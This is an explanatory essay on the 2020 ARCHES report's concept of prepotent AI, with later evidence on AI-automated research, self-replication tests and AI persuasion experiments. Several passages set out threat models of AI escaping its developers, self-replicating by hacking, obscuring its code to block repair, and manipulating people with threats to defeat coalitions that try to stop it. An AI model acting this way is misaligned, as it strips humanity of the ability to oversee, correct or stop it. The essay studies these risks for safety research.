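# Prepotent AI and delegation among many humans and many AI systems in the 2020 ARCHES report

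## What the 2020 report is and what it set out to do

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, is a report of about a hundred pages on how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at UC Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montréal. They posted the report to the preprint server arXiv on 30 May 2020. That November, Critch wrote in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that the work had taken two years.

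The main concept introduced in the first part of the report is prepotent AI, which is roughly AI that would change the Earth as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. The report also classifies ways of delegating tasks to AI by the number of humans and the number of AI systems. A longer part then covers twenty-nine research directions and how each bears on human survival. On his web page for the report, Critch says he wanted to show how many different kinds of AI research matter for existential safety and to introduce prepotence, a weaker property than superintelligence but one he thought sufficient for a substantial risk of extinction.

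Critch and Krueger wrote for AI developers and researchers, few of whom were used to discussing extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch attributed this to a culture in which computer scientists describe only the benefits of their work, partly to win grants. The culture was starting to change by 2020, when the machine learning conference NeurIPS had begun to require a statement of possible harms with each paper, but extinction remained harder to discuss. Some researchers told Critch there was no reason to worry when robots could not yet fold laundry. Others said that humanity would of course die out once it had built something smarter than itself, and that this was natural. Among researchers polite enough to have the conversation, he very roughly guessed that at least 30% would grant that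 the danger might be real, up from almost none six years earlier.

### Alignment and existential safety

Much of the earlier research that Critch and Krueger discuss is called AI alignment. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. It is hard to write down what one wants. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine researchers who ask an advanced system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might accept a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that work fast and badly damage the biosphere, even though both plans answer the request.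 Someone has to specify an objective that excludes the laboratories, and this may be harder with a more capable system because it is also better at finding loopholes.

In technical work, according to Critch, alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. He distinguishes a system that tries to do this (intent alignment) from one that succeeds (impact alignment). A system that tries to find a cure but poisons a river by mistake is intent aligned but not impact aligned. Some writers also use "alignment" for the much broader aim of society developing and using AI in line with human values generally. Critch thinks that aim deserves a name but doubts that "alignment" will keep that meaning outside a small community.

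The report defines existential safety as preventing human extinction, which only partly overlaps with alignment. A shopping program that keeps ordering the wrong shoes is misaligned but doesn't threaten anyone's survival. Critch and Krueger also think that many systems, each doing what its owner wants, could together cause a disaster that no owner wants, and much of the report depends on that possibility.

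ARCHES focuses on human extinction, which is only one kind of "existential risk" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term. Bostrom, who did most to establish it, applies it to anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian regime that lasted forever. Critch and Krueger chose the narrower target because it is concrete and people agree about it more easily. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said that computer scientists strongly dislike anything vague, and that whether humans exist is about as clear a question as one can find. He also feared that people who work to prevent other great harms would disagree over whether those harms are worse than extinction. For the broader class of risks, he preferred the phrase "societal scale risk".

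The report's focus on extinction excludes catastrophes with survivors and futures in which humans live on in misery. The report also leaves out weapons that humans might develop with the help of AI. The concept of extinction itself is somewhat imprecise. If every biological human were gone but digital copies of human minds were still running, it is unclear whether humanity would be extinct. Critch and Krueger leave this open because they suspect that the answer would change little in present-day research. That seems fair for research planning, but it means that the agreement they count on doesn't extend to unusual cases like this one.

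Critch soon dropped the narrow definition. In his November post, he defined existential safety to cover any risk from AI at least as morally serious as extinction, and Burden et al. later adopted the same wording. The broader definition requires deciding what is as bad as extinction, a question the report had deliberately avoided.

A second confusion concerned the term "AI safety". People worried about extinction had been using it as a euphemism for that concern, and Critch had often heard people say, as a result, that the navigation of self-driving cars "is not really AI safety". He wanted to restore the ordinary meaning of "safety", which usually concerns acute harms at one place and time, such as a crash. A threat to the species may unfold over years and involve many parties, so he thought it had as much in common with ethics as with safety, taking ethics to mean rules that keep many agents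 from ruining things for one another.

A standard of reliability that would satisfy the maker of a single product can also be far too weak for a world full of such products. Critch supposes that some operation involving AI happens a million times and that a single failure could be fatal to humanity. To be even 55% sure that all of them go well, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is roughly 0.55. This calculation assumes that the operations are independent. Copies of one program would tend to succeed or fail together, so the reliability required of each would be less extreme.

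### What counts as an AI system

Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as "any collection of one or more automated decision-making units". The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who made them. A single spam filter is an AI system, as are the trading programs of a dozen rival banks taken together, and an entire economy of automated companies would be one too. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, so on a literal reading a thermostat might qualify. Since the definition doesn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, the report relies on the concept of prepotence to do so.

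The breadth is deliberate, because many of the best-known arguments for danger from advanced AI start from a rational agent that acts to maximise expected value. Burden et al. describe how writers of the 2000s, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, came to reason about advanced AI in this way. For example, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that humans are using and to resist anyone who tried to change it. A reader who doubts that future AI will have goals in this sense can reject these arguments at their first premise.

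Critch and Krueger wanted to keep those readers. They classify AI systems by the effects they would have on the world, regardless of how they work internally. They also describe the relation between people and machines from the human side, as delegation, in which people hand over responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Neither idea requires a machine to believe or want anything, and the focus on delegation keeps attention on the humans who are accountable for it.

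ARCHES aims to base fewer arguments on the beliefs and desires of AI systems. It does not say that AI systems lack agency, and it allows that these concepts may make sense for some of them. Its central definitions do not depend on the language of goals, though the report sometimes uses that language. In one scenario, a running program acquires its own deployment as a goal and escapes its developers, which is the older picture of the dangerous agent.

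If any collection can count as one system, the number of systems is partly a matter of choice. The report's classification of delegation depends on that number, so Critch and Krueger have to supply a separate test for how to count systems.

### The five earlier agendas

Near the end of the report, Critch and Krueger compare it with five research agendas from 2014 to 2018. The comparison supports one of their main claims, that technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt primarily with one human stakeholder and one AI system. This criticism includes their own work, since Critch co-wrote the agenda by Taylor and colleagues and Krueger co-wrote the one on reward modelling.

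The oldest of the five is Soares and Fallenstein's, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 under another name, and Critch had once been a research fellow there. MIRI announced the agenda in December 2014, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, under its first title, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Critch and Krueger credit the agenda with introducing the concept of alignment for AI systems, although Critch told the Future of Life Institute that the idea goes back to 2002.

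Soares and Fallenstein name three challenges: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers to improve it. The claim about one human and one system fits this well, because there is one agent and the programmers appear as a single party with a single purpose. But a footnote extends the intended beneficiaries to all sentient beings. What the agent should do when those beneficiaries disagree could perhaps be part of specifying beneficial goals, but Soares and Fallenstein do not make it a separate challenge.

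Taylor and colleagues also treat the operators as a single party, asking how to keep a learning system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". Their eight topics include systems that detect when their training data leave a case ambiguous, systems that act so that an overseer can judge their performance, and systems that stop once they have done a task well enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its problems include side effects, "reward hacking" (in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective) and differences between the conditions of training and those of use. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues, including Krueger, again considered a user and an agent, asking how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They proposed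 learning a reward function from human feedback and then training the system to maximise it.

The exception is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Critch and Krueger grant that its section on law and ethics can be read as dealing with several stakeholders. So the claim holds for four of the five agendas, which is enough to justify the word "primarily".

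However, the claim holds only for researchers who called their work AI safety, which is how the report words it, and not for computer science as a whole. The comparison also drew on a particular circle. Two of the five agendas came from MIRI, Taylor and colleagues cite three of the other four, and Critch and Krueger chose which agendas to compare. Elsewhere in computer science, people had long worked on problems with more than one stakeholder. Critch himself lists several such fields, including fairness and accountability in machine learning, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

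They also complain, less convincingly, that the agenda of Taylor and colleagues does not address the modelling of human cognition. But one of its eight topics is how to train systems to imitate humans doing complex and difficult tasks. Imitating what people do is different from modelling how they think, but the two are close enough that the complaint needs qualifying.

Critch and Krueger also observe that none of the five discusses existential risk directly, though Soares and Fallenstein come near it when they warn of "catastrophic damage". Critch told the Future of Life Institute that any page of their agenda still reads perfectly well if you pretend it is about personal assistants or household robots. The same is true of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He insisted that this was no criticism, because it let people who found extinction a ridiculous subject join in the work. He wanted ARCHES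 to keep extinction in view throughout, so that it could not be read as if it were about household robots, and he expected this to put some readers off.

### What the report does not argue

ARCHES includes little about how likely extinction is. Critch and Krueger call existential risk from AI physically possible, very important if it occurs, and plausible within this century, but they do not argue that it is likely. They also judged the AI of 2020 too limited to pose such a risk. Their question was about the next hundred years, so objections based on those limits do not really apply.

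Critch's explanation was tactical. He wanted readers to spend time considering the hypothesis that the risk is real and that research can reduce it, without first having to agree on a number. Someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can both use the report. This is reasonable for readers who are already willing to do that, but anyone who wants to know whether the subject is worth a career will have to look elsewhere. The report's one argument about probability is that if someone deployed a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe, humans would probably not survive. How likely such a system is remains open. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), went much further and described the threat from prepotence as "arguably inevitable".

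Critch and Krueger do not rank their twenty-nine research directions. Six months later, Critch published scores, which he called entirely subjective, for ten existing research areas. He gave interpretability, the study of how machine learning systems reach their outputs, 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and gave preference learning, in which a system infers what people want, 1 out of 10. These scores are his opinions of whole fields, and nothing in the report commits Krueger to them.

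Critch and Krueger also do not promise that progress in any research direction would make humanity safer. They discuss possible side effects of each one, some of them alarming. One direction is to find ways to stop careless or malicious people from rebuilding a powerful AI system without its safeguards, for instance by obscuring the program so that outsiders can use it but cannot work out how it runs. They point out that a system that had already gone wrong might use the same techniques to prevent any human from repairing its code.

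## What makes an AI system prepotent

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent, relative to humanity, if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (currently the Earth) in a way that meets two conditions:

- It is "at least as impactful as humanity". The effects on the world would be at least as significant as humanity's own transformation of the Earth so far, including events like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
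- It is "unstoppable to humanity". No group of humans existing at the time would have the ability to stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed that it should stop.

ARCHES qualifies the condition about stopping: "Merely altering the nature of the transformative impact does not count as stopping it." The English word "prepotent" means very powerful or predominant, and Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he chose it because it was an uncommon but existing word. Related words in several Romance languages mean arrogant or despotic, connotations that he and Krueger do not intend.

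An AI system is prepotent only if humans cannot stop the transformation it causes. They may still be able to switch the system off, since the transformation could continue without it. A program that nobody can delete is not prepotent if people can undo what it does. A system is also not prepotent if humans can halt the transformation, even if they can never repair the damage already done.

An AI system isn't prepotent if even a small group of humans can stop it. If one company has a working off switch, for example, its system isn't prepotent, even if everyone else is powerless to stop it. Critch and Krueger use the separate phrase "relatively prepotent" for a different kind of disaster, in which a dictator rules the world through an obedient AI.

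The definition of prepotent AI covers technologies as well as systems. Critch compared a technology to butter, which comes in amounts, whereas systems can be counted. A developer may be right that one system doesn't threaten civilisation, but other people may then copy and modify it until the technology is widespread. All the copies and modified versions together also count as a single system, so AI can be prepotent even if no individual machine is a match for humanity.

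### Why "AI that humans cannot control" is a poor summary

Prepotence requires a large effect on the world, so "AI that humans cannot turn off or control" is closer to what other writers call loss of control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) defines a loss of local control as the people legally responsible for a system no longer being able to control it, and a loss of general control as no human being able to. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a similar definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. If a program spread so widely that no one could regain control of it, but it only displayed advertisements, it would meet both definitions without being prepotent.

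A prepotent system can leave humans with some control. Critch and Krueger allow that people might still be able to channel or direct its effects after it is deployed. This could make a great difference, as when engineers who cannot stop a flood divert it away from a town. This is one reason why the report treats prepotence and human extinction as separate ideas.

The rider about steering is hard to apply in extreme cases. Suppose humans could not halt an expanding machine industry but could steer all of it to the Moon. The industry would continue, but it would no longer be transforming the Earth, so on a natural reading humans would have stopped the transformation the definition covers. Critch and Krueger do not say how much steering counts as stopping.

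### Transformative AI, superintelligence and AGI

The concept closest to prepotent AI is transformative AI, a term Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. It means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute an example of AI that is transformative but not prepotent: a robot salesman that goes door to door and covers the world's roofs with very cheap solar panels. Fossil fuels become mostly unnecessary, and countries depend on each other less for energy, which changes international politics. The robot is not prepotent because people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

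Critch and Krueger say that prepotent AI corresponds roughly to transformative AI that humanity cannot stop. Their full definition is slightly stricter. Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" covers a change as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution, while the impact condition for prepotent AI requires a change as big as everything humanity has done to the Earth, including both revolutions. An unstoppable system whose effects matched only the industrial revolution would therefore be transformative but not prepotent.

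*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) criticises the term "transformative AI" for naming a result, when the aim is to forecast whether some cause will produce that result. The criticism applies equally to "prepotence". Critch and Krueger define the term this way deliberately, since they classify AI by its effects, but this means nobody can tell from a system's design whether it is prepotent. They say that avoiding the accidental deployment of a prepotent system would take a rigorous scientific theory of how to recognise one, which they leave to future work.

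Superintelligence, unlike prepotence, is defined by ability. In 1998, Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. A system could be prepotent with far less ability. A biological virus can destroy a much more intelligent host because it only has to overcome the immune system. Similarly, one overwhelming capability, such as very fast replication, might be enough to make an AI system prepotent.

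Bostrom argued in 2014 that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger read his arguments as assuming that the system behaves more or less as a rational agent. One example is his "instrumental convergence thesis", which resembles Soares and Fallenstein's argument about why agents gather resources. Critch and Krueger consider the assumption unnecessary. If something can transform the Earth irreversibly without being a rational agent, an argument for concern that assumes rational agency leaves out part of the danger. Critch also had a practical reason, which was that he did not want people to put off work on extinction risk until superintelligence arrived.

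*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay by a reader of the report, asks whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent makes sense, and whether it could still be an existential risk. The definition allows for such a system, because prepotence depends on whether a system lets people stop it as well as on how powerful it is. A superintelligence that reliably stopped when told to would not be prepotent, since humans could stop it by asking.

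Critch and Krueger hold that any system that makes the Earth unsurvivable is prepotent. An obedient superintelligence is not prepotent, so it could not be unsurvivable in their sense, but somebody could still use it to design a weapon that killed everyone. The report leaves this danger aside.

A system doesn't need artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be prepotent, and having it wouldn't necessarily make a system prepotent. AGI has no agreed definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists several uses of the term, including a system that is as intelligent as a human in some general sense, one that can do anything a given human can do (it is often unclear whether this is an average human or the best one), one that learns as humans learn, and sometimes just "the big AI thing". All but the last define AGI as matching humans in some way. A single machine that matched one person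 could no more overpower humanity than one person could. A very large number of copies might, depending on their speed and resources, which these definitions don't specify.

### Deployment events

Prepotence concerns what a system would do if someone deployed it. A prepotent system that is still in a laboratory has not changed the Earth, and people can still decide not to deploy it. Critch and Krueger therefore define a prepotent AI deployment event, which happens either when someone deploys a prepotent technology or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They count both because humanity's position afterwards is much the same in either case.

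ARCHES defines the same kind of event for transformative AI and for unsurvivable AI. Unsurvivable AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions that humans cannot survive, and the report calls it "misaligned prepotent AI" (MPAI). Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word, but some readers of drafts preferred "misaligned".

Since all unsurvivable AI is prepotent and all prepotent AI is transformative, the events can only happen in one order:

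T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(unsurvivable)

Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable events may coincide or be years apart. After a transformative event, a huge change is coming, but humanity may be able to stop or reverse it. After a prepotent event, humanity can at best influence the change. After an unsurvivable event, humanity can no longer prevent its own extinction, though people may live for a long time. In Critch's example, a technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085 if nothing the humans alive that year could do would prevent human extinction.

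A system in use can become prepotent because it gains new abilities or because people lose some of theirs, since prepotence is defined relative to humanity. In one of the report's scenarios, a conflict destroys humanity's resources or coordination, and people can then no longer control or survive the effects of a system that has not itself changed. Even a thorough safety test before release would not catch this, because it would compare the system with humanity as it was at the time of the test.

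### Four hard cases

An AI system can be prepotent without being unsurvivable. Critch imagines one that nobody can stop and that builds infrastructure around the world to look after everyone's health and education, perhaps forever. The definition of prepotence doesn't depend on whether the transformation is good or whether anybody wants to stop it. Some people would still object to such a system, either because they feared it or because being unable to stop it violated their principles. Critch thinks that if we reflected enough on human autonomy, we might conclude that anything humans cannot stop is wrong for that reason alone.

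Computer viruses copy themselves, but they are not prepotent. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that they have long been able to spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without making the internet collapse. They clearly fail the impact condition. They may also fail the unstoppability condition, because their spread is almost irreversible in a world where people do not cooperate to remove every copy. If all of humanity agreed to wipe or destroy every infected machine, it could probably get rid of any existing virus, at enormous cost. But a program that built physical copies of itself and used up the Earth's resources before anyone could intervene would be prepotent, even if it had little general intelligence. Critch found this less plausible than AI that does its own science and manufacturing, but he had no strong position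 on it.

A pathogen designed with the help of AI could cause an unstoppable plague, but it makes no automated decisions, so it isn't an AI system and cannot be prepotent AI. It is harder to say whether the AI that helped design it is prepotent. On a broad reading of the definition it is, because deploying it led to the plague. ARCHES avoids the problem by excluding "hazardous deliverables" from its scope, meaning dangerous technologies that advanced AI helps humans to develop. This exclusion does not settle how the definition applies to the AI.

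In a footnote, Critch and Krueger raise a similar question and leave it open. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable, did A bring that about? The exclusion seems reasonable if a person asks for the design, makes the pathogen and releases it, but much less so if an AI system orders the materials and arranges the release itself.

The pathogen is also an odd case for the impact condition. A plague that killed every human might leave the soil, seas and air much as they were, so it may not transform the Earth as much as humanity has. Every unsurvivable system is automatically prepotent only if the disappearance of humanity counts as a transformation of that size.

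Suppose that AI systems run most of the world's food supply and that hardly anyone remembers how to do it without them. Engineers can still cut the power, but millions of people would starve before others rebuilt the old methods. Critch's closest comparison is electricity. He told the Future of Life Institute that if all humans decided today never to use it again, they could probably manage, although it would be very difficult. By that standard, people could probably stop the AI-run food system too, at least gradually. Yet he also called this kind of dependence a major way for AI to become prepotent, so he must think that a shutdown can do enough harm that it no longer counts as an option. Critch and Krueger don't specify how much harm that is, but there must be a limit, since a shutdown that starved everyone would be useless.

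Even then, a system that only took over the existing food supply might not meet the impact condition. It would also have to change the Earth itself, for instance by remaking farmland and rivers on a vast scale.

Dependence of this kind can grow without anyone choosing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a series of small, apparently sensible decisions in which each gain in efficiency makes people rely more on AI and then need more of it to keep up. It would be very hard to say when a prepotent deployment event occurred in such a process.

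People may also lose skills as they come to rely on AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked with an AI assistant that was then removed without warning. Without it, they solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This is far less serious than being unable to feed a country, but it shows how people can become less able to replace a machine even when the machine hasn't improved.

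Chin and colleagues would judge the food system differently. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they include a reliable supply of food among those goals. In their view, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI, so people who could count on having food would still be in control in the way that mattered, even if they could never switch the system off. Prepotence depends on whether people could stop the transformation, regardless of how reliably the system feeds them.

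### When humanity could stop a system but never does

Suppose that rival countries run highly automated industries that are slowly poisoning the planet. Each would shut its industry down if the others did, but none will go first. These industries are not prepotent, even if negotiations fail for decades, because the poisoning would end if everyone agreed to stop. A prepotent deployment event occurs only if and when even a united humanity can no longer stop the process. Critch makes a similar point about climate change. People may not stop it, but they would succeed if every human agreed now to do so.

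It is not entirely clear what "agreed" means here. In the definition, everyone agrees that the transformation *should* stop, meaning that they want it to, whereas in Critch's remark about climate change, everyone agrees *to* stop and then does so. In another of his examples, people agree only in the first sense. An AI system is so socially skilled that it uses threats, offers and whispers to break up every attempt to organise against it. Everybody wants it to stop, but nobody can keep a coalition together for long enough. Critch counts this system as prepotent. But if a shared wish and a failure to organise were always enough, the poisonous industries would be prepotent too, because everyone wants the poisoning to end.

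The best explanation for the difference between these verdicts is that the manipulative system itself defeats the people who try to stop it, whereas distrust of one another holds back the rival countries. To apply the test on this reading, we assume that people are willing to act together but not that they have the means. The scenario in which a conflict destroys coordination then fits this reading only if the conflict has destroyed such things as communications and institutions, and not just goodwill.

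The unanimity test has a drawback in a framework concerned with coordination. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that, in his opinion, most of the likeliest risks are those for which nobody in particular is responsible. In such cases, the most important years are those when people could still stop the process but don't, and prepotence, the report's central concept, does not yet apply. It might never apply, because humanity could keep the ability to save itself until the very end and still die out. Critch and Krueger do mention willing extinction, but they place it within prepotent AI, and "willing" hardly describes people who all wanted to survive.

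Some definitions of loss of control cover these years better. The *International AI Safety Report* includes "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes this to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI, and describes oversight as becoming impractical or impossible. The word "impractical" extends this description to systems that humans could stop in principle.

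Chin and colleagues go further, holding that a deadlocked government that cannot pass any bill has lost the ability to set goals, and with it some control, although nothing has overpowered it. Humanity would have lost control in the same way if it could not agree to stop a dangerous system. The drawback of such a broad concept is that the term alone does not distinguish a routine deadlock from an irreversible situation, since they accept that control comes in degrees and that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time.

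The best defence of the unanimity test is that it separates transformations humanity has failed to stop from those it can no longer stop. As long as a united humanity could stop a transformation, treaties and protests are worth the effort, and people can succeed after many failures. Critch's hope for climate change rests on this. Once humanity loses the ability to stop a transformation, even full agreement can't restore it. Without the test, "unstoppable" would also cover any large process that governments have so far failed to stop, including the burning of fossil fuels, and an AI system could count as unstoppable merely because its owners were stubborn.

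The test also makes prepotence somewhat easier to assess. Working out whether humans could stop a system if they all tried is hard, but predicting whether they will agree to try is harder, and depends in large part on factors unrelated to the system. This justifies leaving political failure out of the definition, but the analysis still has to include it. Critch and Krueger cover it under uncoordinated development, where a failure to agree is one of the causes of prepotent AI.

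## Routes to prepotence and the argument that it would be lethal by default

Critch and Krueger think a prepotent AI system is probably physically possible. Evolution produced humans, and there is no reason to expect it to have produced the greatest possible ability to control the physical world. The report names three capabilities that might each make a system prepotent, though there may be others: technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen.

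Researchers have since tested AI systems for early forms of all three. The systems' results have improved quickly, but the tests don't measure prepotence, which depends on what a united humanity could do in response.

### Technological autonomy

ARCHES calls a system technologically autonomous if it could outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. Such a system might build a prepotent system. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific activity until humans could not contend with it, just as other animals cannot contend with human industry.

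The closest evidence comes from companies that use AI to develop better AI. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported one such figure from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, discussed the same figure in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing new models fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Many of these numbers are the companies' own estimates.

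A company can hand much of its research to AI without progressing much faster, for instance if its staff then spend their time checking the results. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore looked at Anthropic's pace of progress. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its researchers interviewed staff and studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that they found Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that percentage. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants.

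METR warned that its index might exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still explain the data as a single jump, with no other change of pace. He adds that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation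 relies on only about a year of faster progress at one company.

METR measured how much faster one company improves its software when its staff have AI to help them. Even a precise figure for that speed-up would not show how close Claude is to technological autonomy, which would require a system to outperform all the leading experts combined, in fields that include manufacturing as well as programming. AISI's *Technical primer*, also published in November 2026, notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. None of the figures measure what would happen if people tried to stop a system. They matter to prepotence mainly because faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to test for them.

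### Replication speed

Critch and Krueger illustrate the capability of very fast replication with a virus that kills a more intelligent host. The virus takes apart the host's cells for material to copy itself, and the host dies as a side effect. An AI system with this capability would similarly use up the Earth's physical resources, too quickly for civilisation to intervene.

The analogy shows that this is possible in principle but is less useful for judging how likely it is to happen to humanity. An animal has one immune system, whereas humanity has many governments and companies that can respond in different ways, and a virus that kills one animal usually leaves the species alive. A virus also copies itself using machinery already inside the cells it infects, while an AI system that made physical copies of itself would need mines, factories and energy, or some technology that replaced them.

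The danger depends heavily on speed. Starting from a single copy, a system that doubled in number every hour would reach a billion copies in about 30 hours. If it doubled every month, reaching a billion would take two and a half years, and people would have time to organise a response.

So far, researchers have mostly tested whether AI can copy software onto computers that already exist. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations of the separate skills this would take. The best of the first seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the evaluations, and on the hardest versions of 9. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the evaluations over time. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did worst in the later stages,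 and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

Anthropic published newer tests of self-replication on 12 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security measures. Anthropic predicted that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, but it expected such systems to spread slowly.

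The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that AI agents' success rate at replicating themselves by hacking rose from 6% to 81% in a year in a laboratory test by Palisade Research, a security research group. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI going out of control on its own.

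These tests show that an ability people once discussed only in theory now exists in a weak form. But a program that copies itself onto existing computers does not consume the Earth's resources as the report's example requires, and it can never occupy more machines than people have built. A success rate also does not measure how fast the copies would multiply or whether people could remove them. AISI says that a model could pass all the component tests and still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

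### Social acumen

Critch and Krueger use "social acumen" to mean the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Their example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's influential use of language during political unrest. The example shows that words can help cause a catastrophe, but Hitler also depended on police and soldiers, and other countries defeated him. A system that became prepotent through social acumen would have to prevent such opposition from forming or succeeding.

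The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

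The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, and none was higher than the AI average.

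AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI send short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. So the experiments do not show that AI understands people better than a good debater does, and "acumen" may be the wrong word for its ability. But this hardly matters for prepotence, because a system that took over by overwhelming people with arguments would be just as hard to stop.

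AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

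Moving someone a few points on a scale is very different from getting a government to surrender its power stations. The participants had volunteered, little was at stake, and nobody argued the other side. In real politics, opponents could use the same AI models to argue back. But each experiment measured the effect of a single short conversation, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. It is still unknown whether the effects build up over many conversations. A system might also need to persuade only a few people in important positions, such as those who decide whether to shut it down, and an average over thousands of survey participants is weak evidence of how easily those few could be persuaded.

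### Unsurvivable AI and the Human Fragility Argument

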